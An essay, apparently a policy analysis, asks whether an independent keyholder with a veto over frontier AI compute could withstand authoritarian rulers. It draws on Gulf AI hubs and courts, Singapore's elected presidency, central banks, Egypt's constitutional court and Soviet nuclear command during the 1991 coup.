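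In November 2017 the king dismissed Prince Mutaib, a son of the previous king, as head of the National Guard. The authorities then detained him in a Riyadh hotel, along with other princes, officials and businessmen, in what they called an anti-corruption campaign. In 2020 they detained bin Nayef and one of the king's brothers. Mutaib had commanded a separate army and bin Nayef had commanded the police, but this did not protect either man.

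Princes still run these ministries. The crown prince's younger brother has been defence minister since 2022, and a nephew of bin Nayef has been interior minister since 2017. But these princes owe their posts to the king and the crown prince and have not had decades to build a following, so their presence in the cabinet does not mean the family still shares power.

The family's check on the ruler may have depended on a particular generation of brothers, who shared power after 1964 and were roughly equal in rank. Most of the powerful ones had died by early 2015. Another explanation, based on Myerson's model, is that the crown prince could remove his rivals one at a time because they did not act together after the first removal. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one, sharing posts could help a dynasty survive, as Herb argues, without keeping the ruler under the family's control.

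Abu Dhabi is harder to judge. In January 2026 the emirate moved ADQ, a $263 billion fund that Sheikh Tahnoon had chaired, into a newer fund called L'imad. Global Finance's *Sheikh Khaled bin Mohammed bin Zayed* reports that the crown prince, the president's eldest son, directly supervises L'imad. L'Orient Today's *In Abu Dhabi, a new generation to lead a sovereign wealth fund* presents the change as part of the president's preparations for his son's succession, but adds that Sheikh Tahnoon kept the larger fund and the AI strategy.

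This could be the kind of family bargain Herb describes, since the uncle and the nephew each came away with something. It could equally mean that the president can move a quarter of a trillion dollars from one relative to another whenever he likes. ADQ's holdings included the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company, so the uncle now has the most influence over the machines and the nephew over part of the electricity. They might be able to refuse each other if they quarrelled, but while they agree, they add no check beyond the president's veto.

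A ruling family with a veto over frontier AI compute would mainly protect itself, as the courtiers in Myerson's model do. That would leave most people in the UAE unprotected, since roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners whom the state can deport.

### Courts with foreign judges

Companies in the UAE can take many disputes to courts outside the ordinary judicial system. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district founded in 2004, has its own commercial laws and courts. The courts work in English, and many of their judges come from England and other common-law countries. The Abu Dhabi Global Market, a similar district, applies English common law directly.

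Both courts hear civil cases from their districts, including contract, company and employment disputes, and companies elsewhere can choose them in a contract. The federal law that allows such districts exempts them from federal civil and commercial law but not from criminal law. A judge in the Abu Dhabi district could therefore decide whether G42 had broken a contract with an American operator, but if the police arrested the operator's engineers, the ordinary courts would hear the case.

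Those courts can be harsh in security cases. In 2018 one of them sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, to life in prison for spying, which he denied. His family said the hearing lasted five minutes. The president pardoned him within a week, after protests from the British government.

The rulers could also abolish the special courts, since neither emirate has an elected legislature that could stop them. In September 2021 the ruler of Dubai issued a decree that abolished the Dubai district's arbitration institute, which many companies had named in their contracts, and moved its work to another centre in the city. In 2016 another decree created a tribunal, chaired by a senior judge from the ordinary courts, to decide whether a disputed case belongs to the district's courts or to the ordinary ones.

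Their record against governments is respectable in financial disputes. When Dubai World, a large state-owned group, could not pay its debts in 2009, the ruler set up a special tribunal where creditors could sue the group, and staffed it with judges from the district's court. In 2017 the same court rejected the Kurdistan regional government of Iraq's claim of state immunity in a suit by a group of energy companies. But that defendant was a foreign government, and two Emirati companies led the group suing it.

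Neither court is known to have stopped its own government from using police or security powers. The ruler has good reason to obey an unwelcome judgment about a debt, because foreign lenders would notice if he ignored it. But a judgment against surveillance would threaten his security powers, which he may value more than investors' goodwill.

### Data under foreign law

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign law apply inside data centres in the country. Many lawyers call these centres "data embassies". Estonia has had one in Luxembourg since 2018, where it keeps copies of important state records under its own control.

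DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) sets out three types:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would have a data centre, or part of one, to itself. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains that only that country's law would apply there.
- In an extended hub, authorised companies would serve themselves or others under a foreign country's law, after an agreement between the two governments.
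- In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would run the site, but the customers' content would come under a foreign legal system.

The extended hub would matter most for frontier AI. An American company could run its models near Riyadh under American law. A Saudi official who wanted its users' messages could not simply rely on a Saudi court order, which would benefit both the company and its users.

But foreign law would not control the hubs' power supply. According to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*, the kingdom could revoke an agreement or approval to protect its national interests or over diplomatic problems. Private and extended hubs would then keep their privileges for a period fixed in the agreement between the governments, while virtual hubs would have a transition of, for example, 120 days. An operator could copy its data elsewhere in 120 days, but could hardly rebuild a gigawatt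 of computing capacity.

The regulator holding the key would not be independent either. The crown prince chairs the cabinet, and Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* notes that the cabinet would choose the regulator. The kingdom has not enacted the draft law, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

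If the Saudi statute were enacted, the agreement with the foreign government would probably protect a hub better than the statute itself. A ruler who breaks an agreement with the United States wrongs the country that supplies his weapons and chips, not just the one company whose licence he breaks.

### A dispute over a surveillance task

Suppose an American company operates 200 megawatts of AI hardware in a Gulf monarchy, on a site that a state-linked company built. Strikes have spread through the camps where foreign construction workers live. The ruler's security office asks the operator to use its model to analyze the private messages of everyone in the camps and list the people likely to lead the next strike. The operator refuses because its rules forbid mass surveillance.

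The security office does not repeat the request, but the regulator writes that the site's licence is due for review, and the electricity company warns that it may have to reduce the supply during the summer. Either letter could be routine. If the dispute went further, the state could put pressure on the operator in several ways.

| Threat | Who would carry it out | Where the operator could complain | What it might get |
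|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the licence | The regulator | Ordinary courts | Probably nothing |
| End the lease | The state-linked builder | A special court or foreign arbitrators, if the contract names them | Money, perhaps years later |
| Cut the power | The state electricity company | The same, if the contract covers power | Money, perhaps years later |
| Arrest or expel staff | The police | Ordinary courts, or its own embassy | Release, through diplomacy |
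| Withhold new investment | A sovereign wealth fund | Nowhere | Nothing |

No one listed in the second column could safely refuse the ruler. The regulator, the builder's chairman and the head of the fund may be the same person. A special court could rule that the builder had broken its contract, but the damages would go to the operator and not help the workers in the camps.

Halting the site would cost the ruler money, but little compared with the state's wealth. Stargate UAE's estimated price is $30 billion for 1 gigawatt, which implies about $6 billion for 200 megawatts. If the equipment lasts five years, an idle site wastes about $3.3 million a day, or roughly $100 million a month. Some of that loss would fall on the state-linked builder, but the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority alone manages about $1.18 trillion, more than 10,000 times the monthly loss.

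The state's own dependence on the operator's models is probably a stronger restraint, and might lead the ruler to pressure the operator through its investors instead. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region are discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. A company that needed such money might fear losing it more than losing a month of work at one site.

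If the operator still refuses and the ruler carries out the threat, the ruler is left with an idle building and no list of strike leaders. He could seize the machines, but the operator might have deleted the model by then. It would be easier to run an openly published model on machines that the state already controls. Reading messages does not require a frontier model, so the operator's refusal might only delay the surveillance or make it less accurate. The refusal would protect people much better if the task were one that only a frontier model could do.

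The operator's staff might not refuse everything the public would want them to. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence officers had worked for an Emirati programme called Project Raven, which hacked the phones of activists and foreign officials. One of them, Lori Stroud, accepted spying on foreign targets but turned against the programme when she discovered that it was also spying on Americans. An American operator might also protect Americans first, which might not help the workers in the camps, since few of them would be American.

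The operator would have had more bargaining power before it installed the machines. It could have asked for a contract that listed forbidden uses, sent disputes to arbitrators abroad and let it publish every government request. A sovereign wealth fund with property in London and New York could have guaranteed the damages. These terms would give the ruler more to lose by making a threat, but they might not deter him.

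A dispute of this kind, over BlackBerry services in the UAE, ended in 2010 without either side publishing the terms. That August, the UAE had announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services on October 11 because the authorities could not monitor them. Three days before the deadline, the regulator said the services now complied with its rules. About half a million customers in the country kept their service.

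## Can law protect a keyholder from a ruler or dominant party?

The regulator in the BlackBerry dispute was part of the government, as any keyholder in the Gulf monarchies would be today. Singapore has tried to create a more independent check through its constitution, which since 1991 has given an elected president a veto over some of the government's most important decisions about money and senior appointments. One party has governed throughout that period. The veto does not cover computers, but it is probably the closest existing model for a legal keyholder under a dominant party. Singapore is also a favourable place to test one, because its officials usually follow written rules and its courts are reliable in commercial disputes.

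### Singapore's second key

In the 1980s Singapore's leaders worried that a future government would spend the country's large savings to win votes, or fill senior posts with its friends. The Government of Singapore's *Review of Specific Aspects of the Elected Presidency* (2016) describes their solution as two keys. The government uses the first when it proposes to spend savings or fill a senior post. The president holds the second and can refuse a proposal but cannot make one.

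The financial key covers only "past reserves", which are whatever earlier governments saved. When a new government takes office after an election, everything saved in the previous term becomes past reserves, even if the same party has won. The president can also block the government from appointing or removing the chief justice, the attorney-general, the auditor-general, the police commissioner and the heads of the armed forces, among others. This gives those officials some protection too, because the prime minister cannot replace them alone.

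Under the Attorney-General of Singapore's *Constitution of the Republic of Singapore* (1999), in its text of April 2017, the president serves for six years and may not belong to a political party. Before using the veto on money or appointments, the president has to consult a Council of Presidential Advisers. Of its eight members, the president chooses three and the prime minister three, while the chief justice and the head of the Public Service Commission nominate one each. What happens next depends on both answers:

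| | Council advises approval | Council advises refusal |
|---|---|---|
| President approves | The decision goes ahead | The decision goes ahead |
| President refuses | Parliament can overrule the president by a two-thirds vote | The refusal stands |
| President does not answer in time | The decision goes ahead | The decision goes ahead |

A president with the Council's support can stop the government outright. If the Council does not support the veto, Parliament can override it with a two-thirds vote, and the ruling People's Action Party has always held that many seats. The prime minister's three nominees need only two more votes for a majority on the Council.

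The president usually has 30 days or six weeks to answer, or 15 days if the prime minister certifies that the case is urgent. Silence counts as consent. Silence also favors the government under some of the president's other constitutional powers. If the prime minister blocks a corruption inquiry and the president says nothing, the inquiry stays blocked. If an advisory board recommends releasing someone detained without trial and the president says nothing, the person stays in detention. If a compute key needed weekly renewal, the keyholder's silence would instead block the government.

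Another default makes it easier for the president to refuse. If the president rejects the budget of a state body such as the housing board, the body can still spend as much as it did the previous year, so the refusal does not shut it down. A compute law could copy this rule so that blocking a new training run would not interrupt the services a company already provides.

### President Ong's complaints

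The first elected president, Ong Teng Cheong, had been deputy prime minister and chairman of the ruling party. He entered office in 1993 and took the job more seriously than some former colleagues seem to have expected. On July 16, 1999, near the end of his term, he told a press conference about a "long list" of problems in protecting the reserves.

Finance Minister Hu answered Ong in Parliament a month after the press conference (Hu 1999, *Issues Raised by President Ong Teng Cheong at His Press Conference*). They disagreed most sharply about information. Ong said he had asked for a list of the state's physical assets and the accountant-general had told him it would take 52 man-years to produce. Hu said the president's office asked for the list in June 1996 and got it within two months. He said the accountant-general's estimate was 56 man-years, and was for valuing about 50,000 parcels of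 land, not listing them.

The minutes of the meeting supported Hu on the figure. But Ong had a point about the valuation, since it is hard to guard assets without knowing what they are worth. The auditor-general had independently reached a similar view, and in July 1996 he told the finance ministry that he would require a valuation of all state property whenever the government changed. The ministry sought advice from the attorney-general's office, which replied that the law required no such valuation, because the question of spending land reserves arises only when the state is about to sell a piece of land. The auditor-general then withdrew his demand.

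This was a reasonable legal opinion, but it came from the government's own lawyers. Ong could have hired others, as Hu pointed out, but they could not have made the auditor-general return to his earlier view. After leaving office, Ong told Asiaweek that the list he received was incomplete. He also said he had learned from the newspapers that the Post Office Savings Bank was being sold, though it was one of the state bodies whose reserves he was supposed to protect.

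Ong did use his key once. In late 1996 the Central Provident Fund, which runs Singapore's compulsory savings scheme, sent him its budget for approval. It expected a surplus of S$23 million and planned to spend S$27 million on long-lived assets such as buildings. The president's advisers calculated that the other S$4 million would have to come from savings, which would become past reserves after the coming election. The fund replied that S$11 million of depreciation had already been deducted from its surplus. In cash, it would have S$7 million left over (23 + 11 − 27), so it would not touch its savings.

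The fund was right about the arithmetic. Ong worried that a wasteful government could hide its spending by calling it investment. He proposed to approve the budget and publish his opinion that it drew on past reserves, as the constitution requires in such cases. The prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, asked him to wait. Ong agreed, but also withheld his approval until the government settled which accounting rules applied. He gave way about six weeks later, after the government formally confirmed its existing rules and explained the safeguards against abuse.

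Ong did refuse, and nobody dismissed or punished him for it. His refusal made the government explain itself and put its accounting rules in writing. But the dispute was over a technical question and a few million dollars, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened if he had blocked something the government badly wanted.

Ong's other two complaints were about the income the state earned from investing past reserves. In 1992 the government had decided to protect this income along with the reserves, but it never amended the constitution to do so because later budget forecasts were less favourable. Ong believed the government had changed how it treated the income so that it would not have to ask him for past reserves in the 1998 economic crisis. Hu replied that the income had always counted as current money and that the government had not needed it, because it expected a surplus of S$1.8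 billion from its own term.

Ong and his advisers had suggested locking away half of the income from past reserves. In 2001, after he left office, Parliament amended the constitution to lock away at least half. As president, Ong had no power to compel this change, but he had made the problem public, and the government largely accepted his view.

According to the unofficial election site *Presidential Election 1999*, Goh and his cabinet announced that they would not support Ong again, citing his health, and endorsed S. R. Nathan, a former diplomat. Ong, whose wife was dying of cancer, decided not to stand for a second term. Nathan was the only candidate to qualify, so he took office without a vote. According to a Singapore Government press release, Goh promised the incoming president that the government would give him no cause to use the veto.

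### Changing the rules around the key

In 1994 Singapore's Parliament exempted defence spending and borrowing from the president's veto. The exemption applies when the prime minister and the defence minister certify that a payment or debt is necessary for the country's security, on the recommendation of the top defence official and the chief of the armed forces. Walter Woon, a law professor who sat in Parliament without a party, objected that a rogue government could justify almost any handout as national security. The government replied that Singapore could not risk a struggle between prime minister and president when it might have to go to war.

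Both were right, because a country under attack cannot wait six weeks for a signature, and an exemption that ministers can invoke by certificate does not protect the public from ministers who would abuse it. The president can at least refuse to appoint the chief of the armed forces, who has to recommend the measure.

When Parliament created the elected presidency in 1991, it included an article to protect the key itself from changes like this. Article 5(2A) would have required two-thirds of voters to approve changes to the president's powers in a referendum, unless the president agreed to do without one. But Parliament did not bring the article into force. Goh wanted "at least four years" to fix technical problems without holding a referendum each time.

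This left unclear whether the president could block a constitutional amendment that reduced his powers, a question the Constitutional Tribunal of Singapore resolved in *Constitutional Reference No 1 of 1995* (1995). Another article let the president refuse to sign bills that reduced his powers, except bills "to which art 5(2A) applies". The government wanted to amend that article so that it covered only ordinary laws, not changes to the constitution. Article 5(2A) was not in force, so on a literal reading it applied to no bill, and the president could block the amendment. The attorney-general argued that Parliament had meant the referendum to protect the constitution, and had never meant to give the president a veto over amendments. The tribunal accepted the government's view.

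The tribunal's reading of Parliament's intention was plausible, but in practice the president had neither protection, because the referendum rule was not in force and the president could not refuse to sign. A party with two-thirds of Parliament could take away the president's powers whenever it liked. Parliament took a step in that direction in 1996, when it gave itself the power to overrule the president on appointments.

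In *Oral Answer by Minister for Law, K Shanmugam, to Parliamentary Question*, Shanmugam later defended leaving article 5(2A) suspended, saying that the government would have to spend more in the coming years and might need to change how it drew on investment income. In 2016 Parliament replaced the article with three new ones. The Attorney-General of Singapore's text of April 2017 marks all three as not in operation, more than 25 years after the presidency began. The Parliament of Singapore's *Constitution of the Republic of Singapore (Amendment) Bill* (2016) lets the president set the starting date, but the president acts on the cabinet's advice in such matters, so the government in effect decides when the limits on it begin.

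Meanwhile, Parliament kept changing the president's powers. The Government of Singapore lists amendments to the elected presidency in nine years between 1994 and 2015. In 1998 Parliament took the Post Office Savings Bank off the list of bodies under the president's protection, which allowed its sale. Later changes let state bodies move surpluses between themselves without the president's scrutiny. A 2007 change let the central bank trade new types of security without the president's approval for each one, because financial markets had become too complicated for case-by-case approval. Most of these changes have a sensible explanation, and the 2001 amendment protected more money than before, but the government initiated every change and always had the votes to pass it.

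Parliament could also change who was allowed to hold the key. In 1993 a business candidate for president had to have run a company with paid-up capital of at least S$100 million, and only 158 companies were large enough. By 2016 many more companies qualified, so Parliament raised the minimum to S$500 million of shareholders' equity. It also reserved the next election for Malay candidates, because no Malay had been president in the previous five terms. Yong (2016), in *Parliament passes changes to elected presidency*, reports that all 77 ruling-party members present voted for the changes and all six elected members of the opposition Workers' Party voted against.

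Each rule had a public purpose. The president guards hundreds of billions of dollars, so candidates should understand finance, and in a country with ethnic minorities, a president who always came from the majority would be a poor symbol of unity. But the reserved election also excluded Tan Cheng Bock, a former ruling-party politician who had lost the 2011 election by less than half a percentage point and wanted to run again. He challenged the government's count of the five terms in court and lost. Halimah Yacob, who had been the ruling party's speaker of Parliament until the month before, was the only candidate to qualify in 2017. She became president without a vote.

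Singapore's presidents have used their key most often in emergencies. In October 2008 President Nathan approved a S$150 billion guarantee of all bank deposits in Singapore, backed by the reserves. In January 2009 he approved the first withdrawal from past reserves, S$4.9 billion for wage subsidies and business loans, 11 days after the prime minister first raised the idea. The government used about S$4 billion and returned it by 2011. During the covid pandemic President Halimah approved withdrawals of S$21 billion in April 2020, S$31 billion in May 2020, S$11 billion in March 2021 and S$6 billion in March 2022. The government did not use all of this money.

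No president is on record as refusing such a request. Nathan said he would have refused "scatterbrained proposals", and these were not scatterbrained. Governments may also have made better proposals because they knew someone would read them. Singapore's leaders designed the key to stop a government that wants to loot the reserves, but no such government has tested it. Such a government could amend the constitution first if it held two-thirds of Parliament.

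### Central banks under authoritarian rule

Singapore is only one case, and its ruling party has mostly handled money responsibly. Central banks allow a broader test because many authoritarian governments have made them independent by law. An independent central bank can refuse to lend to the government, which makes it harder for a ruler to pay for favours by printing money.

*Economic Institutions and Autocratic Breakdown* (Bodea, Garriga and Higashijima, 2017) studied 94 autocracies between 1970 and 2012. It used an index that scores central bank laws from 0 to 1 and covers, for example, who appoints and can dismiss the governor and how much the bank may lend to the state. Autocracies averaged 0.45 and democracies 0.48, so they hardly differ on paper. Among autocracies, personalist regimes had the highest scores.

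Rulers have reasons to pass such laws even if they do not intend to obey them. The laws make a country look safe to investors, and the International Monetary Fund began to ask for them as a loan condition. A governor who seems independent can also take the blame when the economy goes wrong. In January 2017 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, removed the head of the central bank after unrest over the release of new banknotes, a release Maduro himself had ordered.

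Bodea and colleagues expected central bank independence laws to constrain a dictator only where a ruling party makes decisions collectively. There, a dictator who wants to ignore the central bank's governor needs the support of senior party figures, who may prefer to keep the rules. Such regimes also depend heavily on favours for party supporters, so a central bank that limits spending should make them less stable.

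The data fit this expectation. Party-based regimes with a score of 0.1 had an estimated 0.4% chance of falling in a given year, compared with 6% for those with a score of 0.8. The estimates show no comparable effect in military, royal or personalist regimes. Party-based regimes with more independent central banks also spent less. The published coefficients imply that moving from 0.1 to 0.8 would cut annual spending by about 2.4% of GDP, compared with average spending of about 26.5% of GDP in these regimes.

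If the annual risks stayed the same for ten years, about 4% of regimes with weak central banks would fall, compared with about 46% of those with strong ones. Few institutions have that large an effect, so some of the difference may come from other features of countries that adopt strong central bank laws. To account for this, Bodea and colleagues used neighbouring countries' laws, which influence a country's own laws but should not directly bring down its regime. The resulting estimates were in the same direction but less precise, and in one version the key estimate was no longer statistically significant on its own.

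The index also measures central banks' legal independence, not how independently their governors acted. The party regimes with high scores included Senegal, Ivory Coast and Niger, which share a central bank with several neighbours. No ruler in that group can rewrite the bank's statute or replace its governor alone, so in each country the bank's independence may be due more to the other members than to the ruling party. The general result does not depend on these countries, since it held when Bodea and colleagues left out each country and region in turn.

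The high scores of personalist regimes are another reason not to judge a compute keyholder by its statute. The statute might matter more in a party regime if senior party figures had their own reasons to defend it and, unlike most of Xi's colleagues, enough power to do so.

If an effective central bank makes a party regime more likely to fall, a ruling party that understands this has a reason to keep the bank weak or weaken it later. In Egypt, the central bank's governor and the finance minister disagreed in public. The government then presented a new law in 2003 as strengthening the bank, but the law made stable prices secondary to the state's general economic policy, shortened the governor's term and had him report directly to the president.

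### A court that grew too independent

Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court is a similar but clearer example of how a protected body can lose its protection. According to the political scientist Tamir Moustafa, in *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007), President Anwar Sadat created the court in 1979 mainly to reassure investors, who remembered that the state had seized private companies in the 1950s and 1960s. They would not believe the president's promise to respect property, but a court that could rule against him might persuade them.

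The court therefore got real protection from the president, who could not dismiss its judges. He chose each new judge from two candidates, one nominated by the court's members and the other by its chief justice. He could legally appoint anyone as chief justice, but by custom he promoted the most senior judge.

The court used this freedom to order compensation for owners whose companies the state had taken, as Sadat had intended, but it also struck down the election laws twice, which led to early elections in 1987 and 1990. In 2000 it ruled that judges had to supervise every polling station. Human rights groups and opposition parties brought cases to the court and defended it in public.

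The court was careful about the powers the regime valued most. It upheld the emergency security courts and never stopped the president from sending civilians to military trials. Moustafa thinks this restraint helped the court survive and left it free to act in other areas. It is hard to say whether the judges agreed with the government on security or were afraid to disagree. Either way, the court gave political prisoners little protection, even though it was one of the most independent in the Arab world.

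Restraint did not protect the court in the end. In 2001 President Hosni Mubarak ignored the custom and appointed a chief justice from outside the court, Fathi Naguib, who had helped draft some of the government's most repressive laws. Naguib then brought in judges of his own choosing. Mubarak did this without dismissing anyone or breaking any law. The rules on selecting and removing judges worked together much as Melton and Ginsburg's finding would suggest, but they did not protect the most important appointment, that of the chief justice.

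Chile's court fared better. Augusto Pinochet's military government wrote a constitution in 1980 that set up a constitutional tribunal and promised a referendum on whether he should stay in power. In 1985 the tribunal ruled that a proper electoral court had to oversee the vote. Pinochet lost the 1988 referendum with about 44% of the vote. On the night of the count, the head of the air force told reporters that the opposition had won, and then refused to sign a decree giving Pinochet emergency powers.

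Robert Barros, a political scientist who studied the government's records, argued that the rules held because the heads of the army, navy, air force and police made laws together, and none of them wanted to be at the mercy of the others. The tribunal's ruling mattered, since a rigged count might have left the generals nothing to defend, but the judges had no soldiers and the rules could be upheld by force only if the generals chose to do so.

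### Would a compute keyholder have the same protection?

Investors gave central banks and commercial courts much of their protection from rulers. Investors dislike inflation and confiscation, so they reward a ruler who respects these institutions. Whether they would also reward a ruler for respecting a compute keyholder depends on what the keyholder refuses.

A company that has spent billions on a data centre fears an arbitrary halt most, so it would welcome an independent official who could stop the ruler from closing the site over a political quarrel. Other companies would notice if the ruler removed that official. But, as with the threat to leave a country, investors would mostly use their influence to protect their own interests, and some would profit from the surveillance that a keyholder refused to allow. Egypt's court was likewise safest when it ruled on property.

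Even investors who care may be unable to deter a determined ruler. In March 2021 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed the governor of the central bank two days after the bank raised interest rates. The lira fell by as much as 15% when markets reopened. Erdoğan did not reverse the decision, and the bank cut rates later that year, as he wanted.

Anyone in Turkey could see the effect of that decision in the rates posted at a currency exchange. Overruling a compute keyholder might have no visible effect, because the public can't see a computation and the people it harms may never learn of it. A duty to publish would help. Singapore's president has to publish an opinion after approving a budget that draws on past reserves, and a compute keyholder could have a similar duty whenever the ruler insisted on a run that the keyholder opposed. Publication also has to be quick and automatic,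 because Ong agreed to delay publication when the prime minister asked.

Central bankers also benefit from belonging to a profession. Bodea and colleagues point out that governors and their staff learn shared standards from an international community, above all that they should control inflation and stay out of politics. A governor who refuses to print money can cite those standards, and can often find work abroad after losing the post. People who decide whether a training run is too dangerous or a use of AI too repressive have no comparable profession, and there is less agreement on the right answers.

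The ways around Singapore's president and Egypt's court would also work against a compute keyholder:

| Method | How governments have used it | How it could work with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Redefinition | Egypt made stable prices secondary to state policy | The law counts one long training run as several small ones |
| Exemption | Singapore's ministers can certify a defence measure | Clusters run by the security services need no approval |
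| Withheld information | President Ong learned of a bank's sale from newspapers | The keyholder learns how large a run is but not its purpose |
| Appointment | Mubarak brought in a chief justice from outside | The ruler picks a friendly successor when a term ends |
| Deadline | In Singapore, silence counts as consent | A run starts while the keyholder waits for documents |
| Amendment | Singapore's referendum rule stayed out of force | The ruling party raises the size limit after a refusal |

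Redefinition may be the most dangerous of these for compute, because the government would have to keep updating any compute threshold as developers found more efficient methods. Each update would be a chance to weaken the key for reasons that sounded technical. One remedy would be to require the keyholder's consent to any change in the definitions. Singapore's president seemed to have such a power until the tribunal's ruling.

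An exemption for defence would weaken a compute keyholder more than it weakened Singapore's president. Most of Singapore's budget has nothing to do with defence, so the president still has something to guard. But nearly all the AI uses that the public has most reason to fear, such as mass surveillance and armed drones, belong to the police, the army and the intelligence services, so a law that exempted these services would miss the main danger. A ruler would probably not sign a law that covered them, though, and it is hard to think of an authoritarian ruler who has let an independent civilian body veto the security services' work.

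A ruler is more likely to accept such a law when he expects to lose power. In its last months in power, Pinochet's government made Chile's central bank independent, which limited what the elected government could do after him. Singapore's leaders created the second key with a future opposition government in mind. A ruling party that thought it might lose the next election could want an independent keyholder over frontier compute, to keep its successors from using AI against it. It would need to bring the law into force before the election and protect the keyholder from its own majority too, but a party that expects to win will keep delaying.

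## What have nuclear controls shown about divided keys under one ruler?

Authoritarian rulers have rarely, if ever, let a civilian body veto the work of their security services, but some have divided control over nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union gave launch terminals to three officials. China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so most units have no usable weapon until the leadership supplies one. Both countries set up these systems when no court or legislature could restrain the leader.

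The rulers did this mainly for their own safety. A general with a working nuclear missile could start a war or threaten the ruler. Specialists call measures that prevent unauthorised use "negative control" and measures that ensure authorised orders get through "positive control". Negative control works like a veto on everyone except the leader. In North Korea, an extreme case, a 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un all decisions about nuclear weapons. It also prescribes an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system, which should discourage anyone abroad from trying to kill him.

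A ruler might accept divided control of frontier compute for the same reason, because a security chief with powerful AI could also become a rival. The best-documented test of divided nuclear control came in August 1991, when senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow their president.

### Three briefcases

Hardliners in the Soviet government, army and KGB began a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev on August 18, 1991, while he was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. He was due to sign a treaty two days later that would give the Soviet republics more autonomy. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony that the plotters' prosecutors had published about what happened to the nuclear controls.

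The briefcase was a portable terminal for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff (the military's central command) each had one. All three terminals worked through a command post in Moscow.

Nine General Staff officers had travelled to Crimea with Gorbachev's terminal. They worked 24-hour shifts, three at a time, in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from where he was staying. They were supposed to take orders only from the president, but the KGB ran the telephone lines and controlled who entered and left the grounds. Off-duty officers stayed at a nearby military resort without a radio, television or telephone of their own.

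At 16:32 on August 18, the equipment in the guesthouse went dead. Vladimir Kirillov, the senior officer on watch, could still reach the local exchange by radio telephone and was told there had been a breakdown. A few minutes later he met General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters. Varennikov told him that communications were meant to be off and would stay off for 24 hours, and that the president knew. Kirillov asked the head of the KGB's bodyguard directorate what was going on and was told, "It's none of your business, keep on working."

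In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff unit that looked after the president's terminal. The next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev doubted this because he had just heard on the radio that an emergency committee had taken power. Within an hour, his superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow. He could not telephone the crew until a deputy head of the KGB allowed the call.

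The crew flew to Moscow that evening in Gorbachev's plane, about 27 hours after the lines stopped working. They took the terminal, whose memory was now blank. Gorbachev had lost his key, although no one had broken a code or touched a missile.

The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, was one of the plotters. Tsypkin counts the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, as a supporter too, but this is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) also named Moiseyev as a supporter, but the newspaper corrected this the next day because nobody had established his support and Gorbachev, who had just made him defence minister, denied it. If Tsypkin is right, people on the plotters' side held two of the three terminals, which would have been enough to authorise a launch under a rule that let any two keyholders do so.

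The plotters do not seem to have gained control of the weapons, however. Tsypkin reports that after Gorbachev's terminal disappeared, operators in Moscow deactivated the other two. The plotters had put the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, in Gorbachev's place, and the succession rules provided a backup terminal for him. Only the military could activate it, and there is no evidence that it did. The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force, which held the strategic weapons, reportedly agreed to stop the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces.

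The story about the three commanders deserves some caution because part of the evidence for their doubts about the coup comes from the memoirs of the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who was defence minister by that November. Senior officers who kept their careers after the coup had a reason to say they had opposed it.

### Who could have launched?

The witnesses disagree about what a launch required, and so about who could have ordered one while Gorbachev was a prisoner.

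| Source | What a launch required | Who could have launched on August 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Boldyrev, the officer in charge of the president's terminal | A connection to the president's terminal | Nobody, through that system |
| Roald Sagdeyev, a Soviet space scientist | The president's and defence minister's codes, which the chief of staff would combine | The plotters, if they had both sets and his help |
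| Yuri Maslyukov, head of the Soviet arms industry | For retaliation, only the General Staff | The General Staff |
| Moiseyev, the chief of staff | Codes that he said he had changed | Moiseyev |

Sagdeyev gave the most alarming of these accounts, and several American experts shared his fear that the plotters had all the codes. But he was speaking from Washington as the coup collapsed, before anyone could know what had happened to the terminals. The later testimony about the blank memory weakens the case for that fear, though someone could still have copied the codes first.

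Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper soon after the coup that changing the codes had made all three briefcases useless. His account matches Tsypkin's on the result but credits Moiseyev himself, who had reason to want to dispel suspicions about him. Both versions could be true, since the operators might have been following his order.

Boldyrev's account is harder to reconcile with Maslyukov's. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. But according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, when Boldyrev heard that the terminal had been disconnected, he asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. Valentin Stepankov, one of the prosecutors, concluded that the generals and the KGB had controlled the weapons all along, and that the briefcase was not essential.

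The same article suggests how both accounts could be true. The briefcase sent codes that authorised a strike, while separate codes held by the military enabled the missiles to fire. An unnamed Western analyst told the newspaper that officers could enable most of the systems without authorisation. If so, Boldyrev was right that the president's channel no longer worked, and Maslyukov was right that the generals could have launched without it. Gorbachev would then have had the legal power to order a strike but no veto over one.

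The General Staff needed the ability to retaliate alone because an American strike might have killed the president. If no one else could have responded, the weapons would not have deterred such a strike. Any system that has to work after a keyholder's death must let others act without that keyholder, and the people who can do so in a war can also do so in a coup. Frontier compute has less need for such an exception, since a training run can usually wait until a council has replaced a dead or missing member. A military that relied on AI to defend its networks would probably demand an exception anyway.

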